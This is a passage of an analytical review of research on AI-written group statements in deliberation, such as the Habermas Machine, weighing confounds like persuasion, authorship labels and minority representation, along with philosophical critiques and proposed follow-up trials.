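*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* tested messages about deportations, vaccine mandates and the legitimacy of US elections. The AI's messages were slightly shorter than the human experts', averaging 171 to 174 words compared with 184 to 188. On some positions that Democrats usually reject, an AI writing as a party supporter moved Democratic readers further than the experts did. The largest difference was 13 percentage points, on the claim that US elections are rigged. These are selected results for particular groups of readers, not the average over the whole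 experiment.

A persuader tries to move the reader's opinion towards a fixed position, whereas a mediator works from the members' opinions and succeeds when the statement matches what they can already accept. An AI could be excellent at persuasion and poor at mediation. For example, it might write a compelling case for lowering the voting age to 16 but miss that two of the five members would have accepted a trial in local elections.

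Skill at persuasion could even make a mediator worse. If members accept a statement because it changed their minds, it doesn't describe the views they shared before reading it. That may be acceptable if they know the statement is an argument, but it is more troubling if they think it is a summary of their own views.

Persuasion could explain part of the 56% preference for AI-written statements, because participants judged statements that gave reasons as well as positions. The predecessor's experiment with withheld opinions suggests that persuasion wasn't the main reason members agreed with its statements. A purely persuasive text should have moved the members whose opinions were missing about as much as the others, but they agreed with it less. Researchers could test this directly in a contest with human mediators by asking members for their position just before and just after they read each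 statement. If members rank a statement highly without changing their minds, it probably describes their shared view.

### Knowing who wrote the text

Most of these comparisons hid who had written each text, and participants in the mediation trial probably did not know which statement the AI had written. A real group would usually know, because its members would have chosen to use the system or an organiser would have told them about it. The preference in a blind test may therefore not carry over to real groups.

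Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, varied whether a bot was labelled as AI in live discussions. Groups of four or five people spent ten minutes in a chatroom discussing whether to use AI in healthcare. In some groups, a bot called Alex introduced arguments that nobody had mentioned yet. Alex appeared as either an ordinary participant or a moderator, with or without "AI" next to its name. The second of the two experiments, which tested the AI labels, had 2,611 participants.

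When the bot appeared as a moderator, it led people to mention more distinct arguments, by 0.23 standard deviations without the AI label and 0.15 with it. The difference between these two effects was not statistically significant. But people in the groups with a moderator bot also felt that the discussion represented them less well. That drop was almost the same with the AI label (0.19) as without it (0.185), so the label doesn't seem to have caused it.

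These results are encouraging for disclosing AI authorship, but participants were not choosing a text to speak for them. Someone can accept a useful argument from a machine and still object to a machine stating the group's position. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't rule out a modest effect, which would be enough to matter when the preference is 56 to 44.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, apparently by Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch. Respondents were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it, and those already sceptical of AI were especially reluctant. Sharoff notes that the survey did not show respondents any AI-written text. They were reacting to the idea of AI facilitation, and some might have changed their minds after reading a good group statement.

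Telling participants which statement an AI wrote could change the result of the mediation trial. Suppose everyone prefers the AI's statement 56% of the time when reading blind, but 30% of people are sceptics who choose it only 40% of the time once they know an AI wrote it. The overall figure falls to about 51%, and the AI's lead almost disappears. If that 30% instead consider a machine more impartial than a fellow group member and choose its statement 70% of the time, the figure rises to about 60%.

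Sceptics may also be reluctant to take part. In the first case, if half of them stay at home, the remaining people choose the AI's statement about 53% of the time. The result looks better for the AI only because some of the people who would have voted against it are absent. Their absence would also skew a later survey of whether participants liked the system, and it would make the group less representative of the public.

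Hiding the author doesn't stop readers from guessing. In the persuasion study, 25% of the people who read the human experts' messages thought an AI had written them, compared with 19% to 27% for the AI's messages, depending on the role the AI was playing. Readers were no better than chance at telling the two apart. If participants in the mediation trial guessed as badly, their feelings about AI would have added noise to the rankings without favouring either side. They may have guessed better, though, because the human-written statements came from ordinary participants in a hurry, not from experts.

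Researchers could measure the effect of the label by showing the same pairs of statements to different groups with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. In the example with sceptics, the AI's statement would win about 56% of the time without labels, 51% with correct labels and 61% with swapped ones. The text's advantage would be the same in all three groups, and the label would shift the result by five points in either direction. Swapping labels means deceiving participants, so the researchers would have to tell them the truth at the end. A trial with only unlabelled and correctly labelled statements would avoid the deception and still show what an organiser cares about, which is how people respond when they know which statement the AI wrote.

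### Whether newer models would win by more

The Habermas Machine beat human mediators by 56% to 44% in trials in 2023, using a language model that is now very old. No published test appears to show that today's models, which are far more capable in general, would win by more. Such a test would have a current model and human mediators write statements for the same groups, and have the members choose between them.

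A paper's publication date can also be misleading about how recent its models are. Hale and colleagues published in March 2026, but their blind comparison used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and the model in their second study dates from August 2024. Dong and colleagues used newer models to judge the statements, but the statements came from the original system. The 2026 Community Notes studies are the best evidence on AI writers now in use. They show AI writers doing better than most people but not all, on a task that differs in important ways from writing a group statement.

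*Habermolt*, from May 2026, compares ten ways of using recent models to write a consensus statement. No method was best at both representing the participants and giving policymakers something they could act on. The comparison covered only ten deliberations, and the judges were two language models. It can help a designer choose between AI methods, but because none of the ten used a human writer, it can't show how they would do against a person.

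In the platform's records, opinions that AI agents wrote on behalf of users without a fresh interview were noticeably more alike than those based on one. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions in one deliberation began with the same phrase. If a current model has a similar tendency when it writes group statements, its statements may be fluent and suit every group moderately well but miss what is particular to each. Members might still prefer such a statement to a clumsy human one, but they would prefer it for its polish.

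In work on the Habermas Machine's predecessor, Bakker and colleagues found that a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained for the task did better than a 70-billion-parameter model that was only given instructions. The larger model did best when it was trained too. So a more capable model should help, other things being equal, but a current chatbot without the Habermas Machine's training and selection might not beat the old system. The special training may matter less now, though, because recent models follow instructions far better than the ones in that 2022 comparison.

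A crowdworker acting as mediator can now paste the five opinions into a chatbot. In 2024, De and colleagues showed posts as screenshots so that participants could not easily copy the text into an AI tool. Without such precautions, a new trial might compare one AI's writing with another's, and a result near 50% would not be evidence that people had caught up with AI.

If the public data include the human mediators' statements, researchers could start cheaply by giving a current model the same opinions from 2023, having it write new statements at the same length as the human ones, and asking outside raters to compare them without knowing who wrote each. The original group members couldn't take part, so the test wouldn't measure whether they felt represented. But it would use the same human statements as the original trial, and including the Habermas Machine's old statements could also show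 whether three years of progress had made any difference.

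## What a preferred statement shows about mediation

Even if no confound explained the preference, and the AI was better at writing group statements, that wouldn't make it the better mediator. People usually bring in a mediator to reduce a conflict or to reach a decision that will last, and participants can prefer a statement that does neither. They can also prefer one that leaves out someone's main concern. Studies would need to measure each of these outcomes separately.

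### Whether groups became less divided

Tessler and colleagues asked participants for their position on each question immediately before and after the session. They used the answers to calculate group agreement, which is the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. If three members support lowering the voting age to 16 and two oppose it, group agreement is 20 percentage points. If one opponent changes sides, it rises to 60.

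In the three main cohorts, the AI was the only mediator. A separate cohort of 372 people in 75 groups had no mediator, and its members rated one another's opinions instead of group statements.

| Cohort | Change in group agreement (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| AI mediation, cohort 1 | +8.6 | 1.9 |
| AI mediation, cohort 2 | +9.3 | 1.5 |
| AI mediation, cohort 3 | +5.9 | 1.9 |
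| Others' opinions, no mediator | −0.5 | 1 |

The average rise under AI mediation was about eight points. One person switching sides moves a five-person group by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one member joining the larger side in one of every five discussions. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. If each newly unanimous group had won over a single dissenter, those switches alone would account for about six of the cohort's 8.6 points.

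Participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of rounds and had not changed in 60.3%. Yet in 66.6% of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. So in at least 27% of rounds, a participant reported no change of view but still preferred the group statement. The quality of the writing may explain some of this, since people who typed an opinion in five minutes may well like a better-written version of it.

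The cohort without a mediator suggests that reading other people's opinions is not enough to bring a group together. But comparing it with the main cohorts only tests AI mediation against no mediation, so it can't show that an AI does better than a person. It also can't show which part of the procedure mattered. Participants in the main cohorts read a statement that combined their opinions, criticised it and saw a revision, and any of these steps could have changed their minds.

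A mediator could also reduce division by steering everyone towards its own view. Tessler and colleagues could check for this in the virtual citizens' assembly because all its groups discussed the same nine questions. They found some evidence that groups moved in a common direction on five of them. Support rose from 60% to 75% for trying to reduce the prison population and from 39% to 51% for easier entry for asylum seekers, while views on Brexit did not move. They then tested whether groups moved further towards a position when more of the AI's statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. This makes steering less likely, although the test could have missed a modest effect.

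### Convergence in rounds the human mediator won

The closest evidence on whether human mediators also reduce division is an exploratory analysis of the human-mediator trial. In rounds where participants preferred the human mediator's statement to the AI's, Tessler and colleagues found convergence similar to that under AI mediation. They suggest that the convergence may come from the caucus procedure rather than anything special about the AI. If so, a group that wants to become less divided might do as well with a human mediator.

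However, the researchers selected these rounds by their outcome, and the rounds a human mediator wins may be unusual. Suppose half of all groups are easy to unite, and their agreement rises by 12 points whoever writes the statement, while agreement in the other groups does not change. Suppose also that human mediators win 60% of rounds in the easy groups and 28% in the others, or 44% overall, as in the trial. Agreement then rises by about eight points in the rounds the humans won and about four in the rounds the AI won. The humans look about twice as good at uniting people, even though who writes the statement has no effect in this example. With different winning rates, the same selection could make the humans look worse than they are.

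Members also read both statements before the final survey. If someone becomes less opposed to letting 16-year-olds vote, the reason could be the human statement she ranked first, the AI statement she ranked second, or the experience of comparing them. A statement can change a reader's mind and still lose the ranking, for example because it makes a good point clumsily. The same is true in rounds that the AI won, so the trial doesn't show whether the AI statement or the human one caused a change in opinion.

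Researchers could fix both problems by randomly assigning whole groups to see statements from only a human mediator or only the AI. They would then compare all the groups of each kind, whether or not anyone liked the statements. They could also measure how much either mediator adds by including groups whose members read only each other's opinions.

### Revision compared with authorship

In the main cohorts, participants preferred the AI's revised statements to its first ones 64% to 68% of the time, and preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. A round of criticism therefore seems to improve a group statement more than replacing the human writer with an AI does.

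Some of that margin may come from people's tendency to value things they have worked for, rather than from the criticism itself. In the critique-exclusion experiment, everyone wrote critiques but the system did not always receive them. Participants still ranked the statements that drew on the critiques higher, including after a control for length (coefficient 0.34, standard error 0.12). If that coefficient is the log-odds of preferring such a statement, the natural reading for a choice between two kinds of text, it corresponds to a preference of about 58% (range 53% to 64%). That is lower than the 64% to 68% in the main cohorts, and almost the same as the model-based estimate of 57.5% for the AI against human mediators. So the critiques did help, but perhaps by less than the main cohorts suggest.

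The margins for revision and authorship are hard to compare for other reasons too:

- When the AI revised a statement, it had the critiques and the first winning statement as well as the opinions. In the human-mediator trial, both writers worked from opinions alone.
- Participants' real votes had picked both the first statement and the revised one. In the human-mediator trial, predicted votes picked the AI's statement, and the human's had no earlier contest to win.
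- The same system wrote the first and revised statements, so they probably read alike and participants could concentrate on what had changed. The AI's and the human mediators' statements also differed in style and length.

If these problems are set aside, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough estimate of how much revision could matter. If human mediators could also revise, and their revisions beat their first attempts 66% of the time, a human's revised statement would beat the AI's first one about 60% of the time. If their revisions beat their first attempts only 58% of the time, the human would win about 52% of the time. Under either assumption, a group with an amateur writer could make up the difference by asking its members for criticism. If the AI also revised and gained equally, it would again win 56% of the time.

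No one has tested how well the trial's human mediators would have used critiques. A tired writer might defend the first draft or make only small changes, while the AI can start again in seconds. But people who draft statements for groups commonly ask for comments and rewrite, and the evidence that this helps is at least as good as the evidence that replacing a human writer with an AI does.

### Minority views in the text

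The AI's statements could win 56% of rankings by appealing to three members of each group and leaving out the views of the other two. Tessler and colleagues therefore measured how much weight the statements gave to each side, again in the cohorts without human mediators.

They used a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers (768 in this case) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question, they found the direction that runs from "disagree" to "agree" and gave every opinion and group statement a score along it. They then modelled the score of a group statement as a mixture:

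statement's score = w × average minority score + (1 − w) × average majority score

The weight w is 0 if a statement takes the majority's position and 1 if it takes the minority's. It averaged 0.29 in the first statements, exactly the minority's average share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised statements. The revised statements were therefore still on the majority's side, but closer to the middle. The researchers think that the first statements appealed to the majority, prompting critiques from the minority, and that the revisions reflected those critiques.

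This is good evidence that the system didn't simply write for the larger side. 96% of the group statements also scored within the range of their members' opinions, so they were rarely more extreme than the views of everyone in the group.

But a position score can't show whether a statement includes anyone's reasons. "We cautiously support votes at 16" and "we support votes at 16 if schools protect pupils from pressure" might score about the same, though only the second includes the concern of a member who fears that teachers will influence young voters. The scores are also approximate, since those for participants' written opinions explained 41% of the variation in participants' own ratings of their positions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* acknowledges that this kind of measure is imperfect, because common ground may involve a new framing of the issue and not just a point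 between two sides.

Proportional weight is also only one idea of fairness. If a policy would be mildly convenient for four people but cost a fifth their home, few mediators would give the fifth person's view only a fifth of the weight. Giving views fair weight in the statements also did not stop opinion from drifting towards the majority. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

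The main text gives no such weights for the human mediators' statements. Outside raters found no significant difference between the AI's statements and the mediators' in whether they included the minority view, even though the mediators could earn their bonus with three votes out of five. The trial therefore gives no reason to think that the AI represented minorities better than the human mediators did.

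*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* also warns that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. If the system misjudges a member's preferences, the vote it simulates for that member will be inaccurate. An overall preference of 56% could easily hide this, because the members it served badly would look like ordinary dissenters.

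### Vagueness and shared mistakes

People can approve of a statement for reasons that have little to do with its merit. Vagueness doesn't seem to be why they approved of the AI's statements, since Dong and colleagues found that the vaguer ones received weaker support.

A mistake that all members share is harder to detect through approval. Suppose all five members discussing the voting age believe that no part of the UK has let 16-year-olds vote. They might all endorse a statement calling for a first trial, even though 16-year-olds can already vote in elections to the Scottish Parliament and the Welsh Senedd. Every member would feel well represented, but the statement would be a poor basis for a decision.

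The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues accept that ill-informed opinions may lead to ill-informed statements. Even the virtual citizens' assembly left out the expert testimony that such assemblies normally include. The human mediators also had only the members' opinions to work from, though any of them could have noticed this mistake from general knowledge. If a mediator had corrected it, some members might have ranked the statement lower for contradicting them, so a mediator competing for approval has little reason to raise unwelcome facts.

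In caucus mediation, members also can't check what a statement claims about the others. If it includes the line "some of us worry about pressure from teachers", each member knows only whether they wrote that themselves, whereas at a meeting somebody would probably ask who had said it. A mediator could invent the worry, or attribute one person's view to several people, and the group might approve of the result because it sounds balanced.

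Zaghouani proposes to deal with some of these problems by making endorsement only one part of the score that picks a statement:

score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how well the statement reflects each cluster of similar opinions, and diversity does the same for minority clusters. Erasure rises when the statement omits an important critique. The Greek letters are weights, which Zaghouani wants facilitators and participants' representatives to agree on in advance. The proposed system would also link each clause to the contributions behind it. To test a link, it would remove a contribution, generate the clause again and compare the two versions. Members could then trace a claim like the one about teachers and challenge a clause that misrepresents them. The method is unproven and still needs testing, and none of its four measures would catch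 a mistake that everyone shares.

### Whether agreement is the right goal

Some critics object to judging deliberation by agreement at all. Palomo Hernández argues that the Habermas Machine is based on a misreading of the philosopher it is named after. For Habermas, people who argue sincerely must be open to reaching agreement, since otherwise they are only trying to impose their position. But this doesn't mean they should end up agreeing, and Habermas (2022) even calls consensus "unattainable". A discussion can succeed by testing arguments and clarifying what divides people, and any result must stay open to challenge. Palomo Hernández thinks the system instead treats the final statement as closing the discussion.

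In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can help deliberation, but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and how far it includes people's different moral views. According to Zaghouani's summary, Volpe reads Habermas as treating consensus as a precondition of the right kind of discussion, not its purpose. Volpe also worries that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in working out a position together.

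Another objection is that people who write in private are not deliberating. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra imagines citizens in separate pods who communicate only with the machine. He argues that the system removes useful friction, because disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand what others value. Without that friction, a group may find wording that everyone can accept while the underlying conflict remains, which he calls an "illusion of consensus". Palomo Hernández adds that participants act only four times, twice to write and twice to judge statements, and never have to justify a claim to anyone.

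These are strong objections to calling the procedure a full deliberation. They are weaker reasons to prefer the trial's human mediators, who also worked from private opinions and earned money for winning approval. They would be better reasons to prefer a human mediator who lets the members talk to one another. They are also reasons not to treat a preferred statement, whether written by the AI or a human, as proof that a group has deliberated well.

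The critics go too far on some points. Palomo Hernández attributes participants' changes of position to the machine's "imposition" of a potential agreement, but participants could reject any statement, and in most rounds they reported no change of view. The critique phase also allows a slow, indirect exchange, since one member's objection can appear in the revised text that the others read, though they can't ask the objector to explain. Palomo Hernández also complains that a language model and its designers chose the questions, but concedes that groups could use the tool on their own questions.

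Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, extend the criticism beyond the design of one tool. In Zaghouani's summary, they argue that treating democracy's problems as technical ones takes the politics out of them and bypasses the organisations that connect citizens to decisions. Parties and trade unions, for example, can keep pressing an issue after a small group stops meeting. A statement written by a human mediator could be used in the same way, so this objection too is mostly about the political role of a group statement and much less about who writes it.

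### The researchers' replies

Tessler and colleagues anticipate the objection about agreement. They write that a group statement need not express a single view, and that people may endorse a statement because they think it came from a fair process, as a form of "settled disagreement". A member who opposes letting 16-year-olds vote might accept "we remain divided on the voting age, mainly over whether 16-year-olds are independent enough" as a true account of the discussion.

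That would be a valuable result, close to what some critics want. But the trial can't show how often it happened, because the endorsement question asked whether participants personally agreed with the statement. The opponent of votes at 16 might rate the sentence about division highly because it is accurate, or give it a middling rating because it supports neither side. Asking separately "is this a fair account of where the group stands?" and "do you share the position it takes?" would distinguish settled disagreement from ordinary agreement.

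The researchers also say that the system's main promise is to make deliberation faster, fairer and possible for larger groups. This makes the 56% less important, because a system that saves time and money only needs to write statements about as good as a person's. The trial supports that for groups of five and amateur writers. The fairness claim rests on the equal votes in the simulated election and on the minority weights, neither of which involves a comparison with people. The claim about larger groups was still a projection, since no group in the experiments had more than five people.

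In their later essay, members of the team accept part of Sætra's criticism. They write that a digital, private procedure may fail to build trust, empathy and reciprocity, and they leave open whether a proposal can last without them. A policy that people support in principle might still fail if they don't trust one another to carry it out. But they also point out that people may be more honest in private. They think the system should be one part of a longer process, which could include experts and face-to-face discussion.

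In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) propose a similarly modest role for AI-written summaries. They would use them to help a public see where it stands, and they warn against treating them as binding decisions. If a statement only starts the next discussion, it matters less that the members never met, and a preference of 56% is enough reason to discuss one draft before another.

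### Approval after more thought

Revel and Pénigaud also distinguish two standards for a summary of public opinion. The mirror criterion is that people should recognise themselves in it, and the reflective criterion is that it should express what they think after weighing their own aims against other people's values. Participants' endorsement is fairly direct evidence that a statement meets the first criterion, but much weaker evidence that it meets the second, because they gave it within minutes of reading the statement.

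In the main procedure, a round took about 15 minutes, including writing an opinion and a critique. Participants answered the final survey on their positions immediately after the last round. Tessler and colleagues report no later follow-up in the main text, so it is unknown whether people still endorsed the statements, or held their new positions, a week later. The virtual citizens' assembly met weekly for three weeks, which would have made a follow-up easy, but each session covered new questions.

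Approval might fade if a member thinks of a consequence that the statement ignores, or hears a better argument from a friend. Participants may also have wanted to seem reasonable at the end of a session about finding common ground. That pressure should have affected the cohort without a mediator too, at least to some extent, but its members did not converge. Some approval might grow if a statement contains an idea that people need a few days to get used to.

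Deliberative polling puts more emphasis on reflection. Organizers give a representative sample balanced information and time to discuss an issue in small groups, and ask for their opinions before and after. They aim to estimate what the public would think if it had a better chance to consider the question. That is still a guess about a hypothetical public, as Revel and Pénigaud point out, but the participants have at least encountered some facts and opposing arguments first.

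A recent trial by a Google DeepMind team that includes Michiel Bakker shows how different results can look when researchers measure something other than approval. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,173 people in the United States to one of three seven-minute activities. Some talked to a chatbot that asked about their views on a policy, what they really knew and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. All participants then discussed the policy by text in groups of three, without AI.

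The researchers scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, a scheme based on Habermas's ideas about good argument. It rates each relevant message on seven dimensions, including how well the speaker justifies a claim, whether they respect counterarguments and whether they try to build consensus. "I'm against it" gets a low score. One high-scoring message accepted the benefits of live facial recognition but argued that searches with a warrant after a crime would do the same job without constant surveillance. A language model scored the messages, and the researchers checked 108 of them by hand.

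Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that had reflected alone. The benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed at the start, and not in the others. Opinion change followed a different pattern:

| Activity before the discussion | Changed their rating before the discussion | Average total change (seven-point scale) | Narrowing of the gap between the most extreme members during the discussion |
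|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 30.1% | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Writing alone | 23.0% | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Unrelated video | 17.4% | 0.79 | 0.37 |

Total opinion change was almost the same in all three conditions, but people who talked to the chatbot did more of their rethinking before the discussion began. If Li and colleagues had measured only total opinion change, they would have concluded that the chatbot made no difference, even though it improved the discussion. The timing of the measurements also mattered. After talking to the chatbot, people reported more empathy for their opponents and a better understanding of their opponents' reasons than people who had reflected alone, but most such advantages were no longer statistically significant by the end of the group discussion.

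The Discourse Quality Index rates how people argue, so it can't simply replace approval as a measure of mediation. A group can argue well and still produce a useless statement. The human-mediator trial also had no discussion to rate, but researchers could apply parts of the index to the written opinions and critiques, for example to see whether members became better at answering the other side over several rounds.

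Other measures would assess a mediator's work more directly. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* mentions consistency within a group, which in deliberation research roughly means that people who share the same reasons also come to support the same policies. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) asks whether participants regard both their agreements and their disagreements as legitimate. By that standard, a mediator could do well with a group that stays divided, as long as its members accept the division as reasonable.

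The simplest addition to a new trial would be a follow-up. A month after the session, researchers could show members the statement again without naming its author, and ask whether they still accept it as the group's and what they now think of the people who disagreed with them. The answers could reverse the original result. For example, acceptance of the AI's statement might fall from 75% on the day to 60% a month later, while acceptance of the human mediator's statement fell only from 70% to 65%.
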